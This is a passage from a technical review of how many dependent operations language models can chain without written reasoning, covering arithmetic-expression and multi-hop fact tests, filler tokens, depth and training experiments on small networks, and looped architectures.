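The results could also help explain the published declines, even though the models in those tests wrote out their steps. If a small model such as Gemma2-9b-it loses accuracy with CoT on the same templates where added depth hurts it without CoT, its written steps probably still leave too much computation for a single forward pass. If the two sets of templates barely overlap, the declines must come mostly from something else, such as misreading the added clause.

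## How many operations current models chain without writing

Word problems test reading as well as calculation, so even a full set of scores on P1 and P2 would only roughly show how many steps a model can chain. Bare arithmetic expressions and chains of short factual questions measure this better. When the best models of late 2025 had to answer such questions immediately, they could chain two to five steps, depending on the kind of step, about half the time. GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, can chain more.

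### Arithmetic expressions

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, generated 3,000 expressions with five to seven operations each, using whole numbers from −99 to 99. One of them is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means division rounded down. The longest chain starts with −35 × 23 = −805. Dividing by 30 gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901, and subtracting that from 133 gives 2,034. The 133 comes from 77 + 56, which a machine can compute at the same time as the first multiplication. The expression therefore has six operations and a serial depth of five. Other expressions in the set can have a depth anywhere from three to seven, because the generator controls only the number of operations.

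The prompt contained ten examples with bare answers and an instruction to give only a number. For the Claude models, the software also supplied the word "Answer:" so that the next token had to be part of the number. An answer such as 2,034 may take two tokens, and therefore two forward passes, but the first token must already contain the answer's leading digits.

Claude Opus 4.5 got 46.2% of the 3,000 expressions right, and 60.4% when the prompt gave the problem ten times in a row. Greenblatt also compared a wider range of models, apparently on a subset of 600 expressions. The last column shows accuracy when the prompt gave the problem once, followed by the numbers 1 to 100. Accuracy is in percent.

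| Model | Problem once | Problem ten times | Problem once, then counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

GPT-4 did little better than GPT-3.5, and since even GPT-3.5 got almost 7% right, some of the expressions must be easy or guessable. *Preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift* describes a separate test with one to ten operations per problem. Accuracy fell to 50% at about 5.2 operations for Opus 4.5, 3.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, and 3.1 for GPT-4.1.

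A typical GSM8K problem takes three or four operations, so these counts fit the earlier finding that models such as GPT-4o could answer a little over half of GSM8K directly. But the counts measure operations, not depth. They also depend on the numbers used, since multiplying two-digit numbers is harder than most of the arithmetic in a school problem.

### More positions, same number of layers

Repeating the problem and counting to 100 both give a model more positions to compute in, but no more layers. The numbers in the count are filler tokens, which are unrelated to the problem.

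In the expression above, one filler position might compute 77 + 56 while another starts on −35 × 23. Later positions can use both results, but only in higher layers, so the longest path from the problem to the answer stays the same. Filler tokens are the same whatever the model has computed, so unlike a written "−805", they carry no result back to the first layer. *Ceiling of a Task* also concludes, on theoretical grounds, that filler does not raise the limit on serial tasks in one pass.

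Opus 4.5 gained 14 points when given ten copies of the problem instead of one. Extra copies don't add layers, so the model already had enough layers for at least some of the expressions it got wrong with one copy. It most likely lacked room for parallel work. Multiplying −27 by −68, for example, involves several smaller products and additions, which a model could divide among positions.

More positions can also partly make up for missing layers, because a model can use them for the extra calculation needed to shorten a chain. So the gain from adding positions doesn't show that depth is unimportant. Greenblatt likewise notes that filler can't remove a bottleneck caused by the number of layers but can still help with very serial problems.

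Repeating the problem generally helps more than adding filler, especially with weaker models. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, five copies raised Qwen3-235B's score from 31.6% to 35.8%, while counting to 300 raised it only to 32.7%. The reason may be that each position can use information only from earlier positions. When the model first processes "77", it has no information about what follows, but in the second copy, the position for "77" has access to the whole expression. One reader of Greenblatt's post suggested a similar explanation.

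The benefit levels off quickly. Opus 4.5 rose from 46.2% to 55.1% on the arithmetic with a second copy and to 59.9% with five, then stayed at about 60% up to 40 copies. Long filler can lower accuracy. Counting to 1,000 instead of 100 reduced the model's score from 58.7% to 55.5%. About 40% of the expressions remained too hard for it no matter how many copies or how much filler it received. If depth limits Opus 4.5 anywhere, it is probably on these expressions, and sorting them by serial depth would be an easy way to check.

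Earlier models could not use filler unless someone trained them to. Pfau and colleagues (2024) taught transformers to do so in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, but only on a narrow algorithmic task. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that this training was difficult and needed a particular mixture of examples with and without written steps.

Greenblatt's results agree with that history, because GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing from either method. Greenblatt names Claude 3 Opus as the first model to benefit from repeats on the competition problems. Its gain from 19.2% to 21.9% has a p-value of 0.016, which is weak evidence in a comparison of 21 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain, from 20.9% to 26.1%, is much more certain.

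### Testing the wording of the prompt

A longer prompt can change a model's answers for reasons that have nothing to do with room to compute. Greenblatt's filler prompt announced that the extra tokens would give the model space to process the problem, and a reader objected that this might simply have signalled that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt then tried several versions with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems:

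| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler and no announcement | 45.2% |
| Filler, announced as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler, announced as a distraction | 51.1% |
| Filler without any announcement | 50.4% |
| Announcement of extra space, but no filler | 45.8% |

The difference came from the filler tokens themselves rather than the announcement. Their content hardly mattered, since numbers, rows of dots and mock Latin all gave 50% or 51%. This control covers only one model and only the filler method. Repeats are harder to check because repeating a problem also emphasises it.

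Greenblatt also cautions that the gains may come entirely from arithmetic, since most of the competition problems involve a good deal of it.

### Chains of facts

A chain of factual questions has no difficult sums. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested questions in which each answer supplies the next question, counting every lookup as one hop. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" has two hops, since Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question adds 1900 to the atomic number of gold, then asks for the birth year of the actress who won the Oscar for a film released in that year. (The addition does not count as a hop.)

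The models again had to answer at once. These are the scores, in percent, of the two best models Greenblatt reports, with and without filler that counted from 1 to 300:

| Model | 2 hops, no filler | 2 hops, filler | 3 hops, no filler | 3 hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, so GPT-4 may have been guessing on the three-hop questions. Every model scored at or near chance on the four-hop questions.

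Opus 4.5 knows the facts and can combine them in writing, but usually fails to combine them in a single pass. It answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, so if its only errors were independent failures to recall a fact, it would get over 99% of the two-hop questions right. In a single pass, it did worse on them than Opus 4, which got only 31% right. With written reasoning, it got 96.8% of the whole set right.

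### Recall, depth and the number of operations

Greenblatt's other tests change one part of the task at a time, which helps show what makes a chain hard. Some questions ask for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. Others add a step by asking for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. In the table, each recalled fact and each addition counts as one operation. The prompts for Opus 4.5 contained each question five times, while those for Gemini 3 Pro contained filler.

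| Question | Operations | Serial depth | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact + fact | 3 | 2 | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Element numbered fact + fact | 4 | 3 | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Adding one more operation to the end of the chain eliminated almost all of Opus 4.5's correct answers. That operation, naming an element from its atomic number, is easy on its own, but the exact sum may be available only in the last layers, too late for another lookup.

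Greenblatt asked models for sums of up to ten separately recalled facts and found that they did clearly better at adding N facts than at following N hops. The depth hypothesis partly predicts this, because a model can recall all the facts in parallel. With three facts, however, the serial depths are equal. Three parallel recalls and two additions make five operations at a depth of three, and a three-hop chain also has a depth of three, or four if it includes the addition of 1900.

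The number of facts a model has to recall one after another predicts accuracy better than the operation count or the depth, neither of which predicts it very well if every operation counts the same. A sum of any length needs only one round of recall, while a three-hop question needs three. If recall takes many more layers than addition, that would also explain why Opus 4.5 solved nearly half of the arithmetic expressions, all at least three operations deep, but fewer than a third of the two-hop questions.

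The gap between sums and chains was smaller than Greenblatt expected, so parallel recall has limits too. Greenblatt recalls expecting models to get about half of the five-fact sums right, but they did worse. Many of the wrong totals were close, though. On six-fact sums, where a typical total was near 288, three-quarters of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were within 10 of the correct total. Its answers tended to be too low, perhaps because it sometimes left out a number.

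Greenblatt then removed the need for recall by adding a table of every possible entry for each hop to the prompt. One table might list who won the Nobel Prize in Physics each year. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. It can therefore usually complete four dependent lookups in one pass, although no model could reliably recall four facts in sequence.

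Attention can copy an entry from the prompt directly, and a model can also combine such lookups in pairs, as in pointer doubling. Recalling a fact from the weights probably takes more layers. If L layers can chain roughly L/c operations, c would be small for lookups in the prompt, larger for arithmetic and largest for recall. The tests with tables therefore rule out a fixed limit of two or three steps that applies to every kind of task, but not a limit set by the number of layers.

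How well a model knows the facts also seems to matter. Opus 4 scored 52% on two-hop questions about better-known facts, compared with 31% on questions about less-known ones. But Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53% on the better-known facts. Those questions also used only two kinds of second hop, so familiarity wasn't the only difference between the two sets.

### Memorised answers and shortcuts

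A model can get a two-hop question right without making both hops. Balesni and colleagues give the example of asking for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Many texts mention the song and Yoko Ono together, so a model may connect the two without identifying John Lennon as the performer. They cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that memorised answers explain most, though not all, of models' success on such questions.

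Balesni and colleagues used invented facts so that the models could not have seen the answers before the experiment. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training data covered 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, it also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models recalled the single facts and usually combined them correctly when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they answered directly.

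Llama 3 8B did combine facts under other conditions, so lack of depth can't explain the failure. Balesni and colleagues trained it on invented facts about fictional people, such as someone's favourite programming language, then asked about real properties of the language, such as its creator. Without written steps, it answered about 20% of the questions correctly. It could recall only about 65% of the real facts, so this is roughly a third of the questions it could have answered. It also did better than chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

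Nobody has fully explained the difference. Balesni and colleagues suspect that when a model learns whom Russ married, it stores "Hay" in a form that suits producing the name but may not work as the starting point for another lookup. They also tried training the first fact into earlier layers than the second, which did not help. A model can fail at two hops even when it has more than enough layers, so low scores on chains of facts are not evidence of a depth limit on their own.

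Greenblatt used real facts but took precautions against shortcuts. The questions link unrelated subjects, such as chemistry and the Oscars, so the combination is unlikely to appear in any text. Greenblatt also left out phrases like "17th US president" because a model may treat them as another name for Andrew Johnson, which would make one of the hops trivial.

Memorisation is also a danger in mathematics. When Greenblatt tried well-known competition sets, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of the problems right without written steps and was no less likely to solve the harder ones. This strongly suggests that the model had seen the answers, so Greenblatt collected the 907 problems from less familiar sources. The generated arithmetic expressions are safer still, because there are too many possible ones to memorise.

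### Reasoning that the tester cannot see

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest in both the arithmetic and the factual tests, but users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt used the model through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models. Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the answer and marked any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. If the model sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter did not pass the reasoning on, the scores would be too high.

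Greenblatt puts the chance of a large error of this kind at a bit less than 10%. A model with a hidden scratchpad should have done well on four-hop questions, but Gemini 3 Pro scored near chance on them. Greenblatt also limited replies to 20 tokens, and raising the limit barely changed the scores.

The method could also make scores too low. For some amounts of filler and repetition, the Gemini models returned reasoning much more often, and each such reply counted as a mistake. This may be why Gemini 3 Pro fell to 31.8% on the arithmetic when filler followed the problem, although filler helped it with competition problems and chains of facts. The Claude results show the same main pattern and avoid both difficulties, since users can turn off reasoning in those models.

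### Models from 2026

The path-finding task in which GPT-5.4 managed seven latent steps also puts every link in the prompt. Xu used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length extend from a central point. The prompt names the end of one branch, and the model has to say which neighbour of the centre leads there. It can work backwards from the end, one link at a time. This takes six lookups on a branch of seven points, so seven slightly overstates the number of steps.

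Xu also set a low standard for success, crediting a model with a given depth if it did detectably better than chance at that depth with at least one number of branches. By that standard, GPT-5.4 reached a depth of five without examples and seven with them, and Qwen3-8B reached three without examples. Models that easily solved large graphs with short branches failed on some graphs with longer branches and only 13 points, so graph size was not the obstacle.

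GPT-6 Astra does much better on lookups. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports a perfect score on 1,000 problems with chains of up to ten. Astra also solved 77.1% of Greenblatt's competition problems without filler, and counting to 500 raised that by 12 points. Extra positions therefore still help a model that can chain many more steps than its predecessors, though not on every task. On a test of strategic decisions with numerical answers, counting to just ten lowered accuracy by 14 points.

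Chains of recalled facts remain harder for Astra than single lookups. In an informal study from September 2026, Subramani wrote 24 new prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and put each to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Three further versions each add one step to the beginning of the chain. The first replaces Belgrade with the national capital furthest downstream on the Danube, the second replaces the Danube with the longest river through Ulm, and the third replaces Ulm with the city where Einstein was born.

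| The question starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Astra probably did not guess the inventor just because few airports are named after one, since the added steps would then have made little difference. The percentages come from 20 or 50 answers to a single question and do not show how Astra would do on other questions with the same number of steps. It was right every time on another four-step question, which begins with a description of Japan's flag and ends with the surname of a physicist. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three.

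Subramani suspects that looping explains the improvement. If Astra runs the same layers more than once, it can recall one fact on the first run and use it to look up another on the next, even if both facts are stored in the same layers. This would help most with chains of recall, where ordinary models do worst. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to looping. Subramani finds this insufficient because some mechanism must allow the extra steps.

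Both studies of Astra rely on OpenAI's own count of reasoning tokens, which was zero for every answer. Subramani thinks it unlikely that Astra wrote out hidden reasoning, partly because it still got some of the hardest questions wrong.

Another measure of progress is how long people need to solve problems that a model can answer directly. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts this at 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5, meaning that the model had an even chance of solving mathematics problems that would take a strong secondary-school competitor that long. The figure had doubled about every nine months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a figure of probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra across a wider range of tasks.

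These times are rough, partly because Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long people would need for Greenblatt's problems. The estimate for Astra includes ten imaginary sets of very long problems on which the analysts assumed it would score zero; without them, the central figure would have been 2.5 hours instead of 19 minutes. Subramani points out that time is also a poor guide to the length of a chain, since Astra often gets wrong multi-hop questions that a person who knew the relevant facts could answer in under two minutes.

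Without written steps, Astra correctly answered 97% of GSM1k, a set of 1,205 grade-school word problems written to resemble GSM8K. Of its scores, this is the most relevant to the decline on GSM-Symbolic. Some of the problems may have been in its training data, but a score this high suggests that one pass is now enough for nearly all word problems of ordinary length. The score also makes the missing experiment possible, which is to test Astra on GSM-Symbolic without written steps. Its score on the base set would be high enough for any decline on P1 and P2 to show clearly.

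## Models trained to reason without writing, with more or fewer layers

Tests on finished models cannot easily separate the effects of too few layers from those of unsuitable training, because models such as GPT-4o and Astra differ in both layer count and training. Researchers can separate the two by training small networks from scratch and varying either the number of layers or the training data while keeping the other fixed. Most of these networks have between one and 24 layers and are trained on only one kind of problem.

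### The iGSM generator

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote iGSM for *Physics of Language Models*. The same program generated the problems used by Puduppully and colleagues. It picks some nested categories, such as habitats, animals and organs, and draws a random graph in which each quantity can depend on up to four others. It then writes one sentence for each stated quantity and shuffles them. Some of the sentences describe quantities that aren't needed to find the answer.

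Puduppully and colleagues give a short example. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The solver must find the number of organs in a salt marsh. Each salt marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 21 + 18 = 39 organs. iGSM works modulo 23 to keep numbers small, so 39 becomes 16, and 21 × 16 gives the answer, 14. No sentence mentions organs per manatee, so the solver has to infer that this number is the sum of a manatee's ilea and salivary glands.

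The generator sets the operation count but not the serial depth. Reading or copying a number counts as an operation, so the manatee problem has five operations, but only three are arithmetic. In the harder version of iGSM, training problems have up to 21 operations and test problems up to 32. Ye and colleagues estimate that problems with 21 operations have more than 90 trillion solution structures. They also kept the training structures out of the tests, so a small network can't succeed by memorising solutions.

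The training solutions perform one operation at a time and leave out everything the answer doesn't need, so the hard part is choosing which quantity to compute next.

### Deep and wide networks that write their steps

Ye and colleagues trained networks of different shapes on the same data. The four-layer network in this table has about twice as many weights as each of the others. The table gives percent accuracy on problems that end with the question.

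| Layers | Vector length | 21 operations | 28 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 71.7 | 46.3 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 960 | 99.1 | 94.6 | 82.2 |
| 12 | 768 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 84.3 |
| 16 | 640 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 88.5 |
| 20 | 576 | 99.8 | 97.0 | 87.4 |

Four layers were too few, and width did not make up for it. A four-layer network with half as many weights did slightly better on average across all the tests (72.2% compared with 68.6%).

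Most of the benefit of depth comes from the first eight layers. Going from 8 to 20 layers adds only five points on the longest problems, and two training runs of similar networks can differ by more than that. On the easier version of iGSM, the 12-layer network that Ye and colleagues trained scored 77.9% at 23 operations, while a network of about the same size that Puduppully and colleagues trained with the same recipe scored 58.0%. The claim that depth is crucial is therefore well supported for the increase from four layers to eight, but only weakly supported beyond eight.

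These networks write their steps, so the result bears on the weaker version of the depth hypothesis, in which a single written step may still need too much hidden computation. Ye and colleagues think this hidden computation is planning, because tracing a longer chain of dependencies before writing the first line may need more layers. They add that layers and steps need not match one to one, and that a network would need less depth if the written solutions it was trained on included the planning.

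Putting the question before the problem raised the four-layer network's accuracy at 32 operations from 27.3% to 53.2%, which fits this explanation. Putting the question first lets a network start sorting quantities as it processes the problem, which leaves less to do at the end. The eight-layer network's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 77.3% with the same change, so it did not benefit, presumably because it had enough layers to do the sorting afterwards.

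Some planning errors have causes other than a lack of layers. A sequel, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), reports that the most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before working out everything it depends on. Networks made fewer errors when their training solutions contained deliberate mistakes of this kind, each followed immediately by a correction, than when they were trained on the same amount of error-free text.

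### Layers and data for chains of facts

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a 12-layer network to answer questions without writing intermediate steps. The training data contained invented facts about 500 people linked by 20 relations, for example that Jennifer's instructor is Robert, and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", each followed by a one-token answer. The test questions combined facts from the training data in new ways.

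The network learned to follow two, three and even four hops in a single pass, but each extra hop took about ten times as many training questions:

| Hops | Training questions | Share of all possible questions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

With half as many questions, accuracy on three or four hops stayed below 7%. Yao and colleagues did not try fewer than 20,000 questions for two hops, so the minimum there may be lower. Anyone who had tested the four-hop network after a million examples would probably have concluded that it could not do four hops, although its 12 layers were enough.

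The amount of training data needed depends mostly on the number of possible combinations of relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 possible two-hop sequences and 160,000 four-hop sequences. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for a model to learn four-hop chains.

The order of training also matters. A network that learned two hops first, then three, then four needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, plus 132,000 easier ones. Mixing the easier questions in from the start helped much less. Extra layers did not reduce the number of questions needed. On a smaller set of facts, with 250 people and 10 relations, networks with 12, 24 and 36 layers all failed at four hops after 40,000 questions and succeeded after 80,000.

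Very shallow networks had too few layers for the task. Yao and colleagues trained networks with two to five layers on the smaller set, using as much data as the 12-layer network had needed. Accuracy is in percent.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

A network needed three layers to exceed 90% on two hops, four layers on three hops, and five layers on four hops. Each extra hop required about one more layer, even though the network had to recall every fact from its weights. Recall seemed to take more computation than any other kind of step in Greenblatt's tests of large models, but it can take little in a network trained for nothing else.

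Yao and colleagues conclude that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops, and they support this with a theorem. If a network with L layers follows k hops, and the positions it attends to do not depend on the person the question starts from, then for some sets of relations

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

where p is the number of bits per number, d the length of the vectors and H the number of attention heads. For their 12-layer network at 16 bits, the divisor is 8 × 16 × 768 × 12, or about 1.2 million. The theorem would not require even a second layer until the chain had more than a million hops, and with 500 people it only covers chains of up to 498.

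The case for proportional growth therefore rests on the experiment, which the paper calls preliminary and covers only three chain lengths. Still, the result is plausible for facts stored in the weights. Pointer doubling, the shortcut that combines lookups in pairs, works well when the whole table is in the prompt, but here the network would have to work out where each pair of relations leads from every possible person.

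The 2025 paper *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* reports that models need multi-hop examples in training as well as knowledge of the individual facts, and it cites other studies with a similar finding. This may help explain why the models that Balesni and colleagues trained could not combine invented facts. Those models were trained on only 450 two-hop questions, compared with 20,000 in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, although they had the advantage of earlier training on ordinary language.

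### Arithmetic in a fixed or shuffled order

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer network on chains of up to five additions and subtractions modulo 23, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. The network had to give the value of c immediately.

When the lines were always in the order of calculation, the network solved every problem of up to five steps. It also scored 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven, lengths that were not in its training data. Twelve layers are therefore enough to chain at least six simple operations in one forward pass.

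Lin and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on problems with the lines in varying orders. These are its scores on problems whose lines were in the original order:

| Steps | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 87% | 57% | 43% | 23% |

The problems in this test were no harder than before, so the network must have learned a worse method. It did about equally badly when the lines were reversed or shuffled. Lin and colleagues found that it had learned to treat the chain as one long sum. In the example above, c equals 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, whatever order the lines come in. This method fails when a line subtracts a calculated value. If b = 3 − a, the subtraction reverses the signs of both numbers in a, so adding everything up gives the wrong result.

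On five-step problems in the original order, the network got 92% right when no line subtracted a calculated value, 20% when one did and 4% when two did.

Adding layers did not fix this, since a 24-layer network trained from scratch was no more accurate than the 12-layer one. More training data did help a 24-layer network that had already learned ordinary language. Lin and colleagues tested it on the hardest five-step problems, in which every line after the first subtracts a calculated value. It scored 5% after the original training, 25% when they doubled the number of problem templates, and 47% when they also used ten times as many five-step templates. The layers could therefore do much more than the network had learned from the original training.

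Large models have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues wrote three-step problems about numbers of apples and told the models to give only the final result. The table shows accuracy in percent when the sentences in each problem follow the order of calculation.

| Subtractions of a calculated value | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 47 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 | 79 | 35 |

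The three columns have the same number of steps and nearly the same wording. In a similar test with equations, GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without these subtractions than on three-step problems with two of them. Neither operation count nor serial depth explains that result, because the nine-step problems are greater in both. Adding their ten numbers in pairs has a depth of four, while the three-step problems have a depth of at most three.

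Counting pairs may overstate how hard a long sum is for a transformer, since attention can add up contributions from many positions within one layer. But the harder problems can also be solved in a few layers, because the sign of each number depends only on how many later lines subtract the running value, and a network could count those lines in parallel. GPT-4o either hasn't learned this method or doesn't apply it reliably.

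### Removing the written steps gradually

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a way to teach a model to do intermediate steps without writing them. They first train the model to write its working, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. They then delete the working from the front, a few tokens at a time, and keep training until the model gives the answer with no written working. The method resembles the staged training that helped Yao and colleagues, but each stage increases how much of the working is hidden rather than the size of the problem.

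A 12-layer GPT-2 model trained on answers alone got 29% of four-digit multiplications right and none of the nine-digit ones. With gradual removal of the written steps during training, a model of the same design got 100% and 99% right. Twelve layers were therefore enough for the task, but training on answers alone had not taught the model to use them.

Multiplication is only a limited test of long chains, because a model can calculate all the products of single digits in parallel. It also writes up to 18 digits of the answer, with a separate forward pass for each. GSM8K answers are usually one or two tokens long, so these scores, in percent, are more relevant:

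| Model | Written steps | Trained on answers alone | Steps removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 17 | 35 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 28 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 38 | 51 |

Gradually removing the written steps during training recovered about half or more of the accuracy that three of the four models lost by not writing them. The fourth, Phi-3, gained only three points. GPT-2 Medium has twice as many layers as GPT-2 Small and about three times as many weights, yet it scored only five points higher after the same training. The change in training raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy by 17 points.

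With this method, GPT-2 Small could not absorb all the steps of 11-digit multiplication. Its accuracy stayed above 70% when some of the written steps remained, but fell to zero when none did. This may be a true limit of the network, or the training may have removed the steps too quickly. In another test, removing tokens twice as fast made the method work less well.

### Looped models

Looping changes depth more directly, without adding weights. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) compared looped networks with ordinary ones that had either the same number of weights or the same effective depth. One task was to add a list of three-digit numbers without writing intermediate sums. Accuracy is in percent.

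| Network | Effective depth | 8 numbers | 16 numbers | 32 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 2 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 38.8 |
| 3 layers | 3 | 97.2 | 78.5 | 60.7 |
| 2 layers, 6 loops | 12 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| 1 layer, 12 loops | 12 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| 12 layers | 12 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

These results closely match what the depth hypothesis predicts. The shallow networks lose accuracy as the list grows, and looping removes the decline. Looping helps more on longer lists, with six loops adding 14 percentage points for 8 numbers and 61 for 32. When the task was to follow 32 hops through a string of letters, six loops raised a one-layer network's accuracy from 49.0% to 99.5%. Guessing would give about 25%.

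Looping also increases total computation, so these comparisons do not completely isolate the effect of depth. The four-layer networks that Ye and colleagues trained help separate the two, because their extra width added computation but not depth and did not improve accuracy.

On school mathematics, the gains level off quickly. Saunshi and colleagues generated problems in the style of iGSM, written as equations rather than sentences, with a depth of at most four. A one-layer network scored 24.5%. Looping it raised the score to 52.3% with two loops, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight. A network with eight separate layers also scored 73.2%.

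Doubling the loops from four to eight added only three points, so something other than depth probably caused most of the remaining errors on the tested problems. More loops might still have helped on deeper problems. The paper prints its example problem with a written solution, so these scores, unlike those for addition, may not measure direct answers.

Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models with up to about a billion parameters on ordinary text. The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of math word problems and four sets of factual questions that the models had to answer from memory.

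| Model | Word problems | Facts from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 9.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 layers, 6 loops | 24.8 | 6.7 |
| 12 layers | 26.7 | 8.2 |
| 12 layers, 2 loops | 34.3 | 9.3 |
| 24 layers | 29.3 | 11.2 |

Looping helped more with word problems than with facts, presumably because facts must be stored in weights and looping adds none. In a test of up to 12 loops of four layers, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, so each doubling of depth added about the same number of points. These averages do not show whether longer word problems benefited more than shorter ones.

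Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a larger looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has eight layers and repeats the middle four, so 32 repeats give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The number of repeats varied randomly in training, so users can choose it later. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, levelled off after fewer repeats than accuracy on GSM8K did. This fits the idea that calculation needs more depth than answering simple factual questions does, but the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

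Later work has extended these designs. The network in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) learns from final answers alone and can run extra loops after training. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) notes that looped designs have begun to scale to general-purpose language models.

The most informative new result for longer problems comes from *StepJEPA* (Elshabrawy, Utiyama and Aji, 2026), which trains networks to represent each step of a solution as two or three vectors. The network takes these vectors back in as input, produces the next step in the same form, and repeats this until a stopping signal. Each hidden step takes two forward passes by default, so the method avoids the limit on a single pass without writing any text.

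On GSM8K, this model scored 45.0%, slightly below the 48.6% of PCCoT, an earlier method with a fixed number of hidden steps. On arithmetic problems deeper than those in training, it scored 60.2%, compared with 23.8% for PCCoT. A variable number of steps therefore seems to matter mainly when problems get deeper. But when Elshabrawy and colleagues trained the same network, with the same loop, without teaching it to predict the vectors for the next step, it scored 27.0% on the deeper problems, so being able to run more passes helped little without training in how to use them.

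### From small networks to large models

Twelve layers were enough for these small networks to handle four hops or six additions and subtractions. By that standard, the large models of 2025 had more layers than they needed. Claude Opus 4.5 surely has many more than twelve, but without written steps it got fewer than a third of the two-hop questions right.

The difference is partly due to the small networks' easier task. They process one sentence pattern, single-token names and numbers below 23, and they can use every layer for that one task. A large model has to interpret ordinary language first, and it may store two facts in layers that are in the wrong order for combining them. One layer per hop is therefore probably a lower limit for large models, not an estimate of how many they need.

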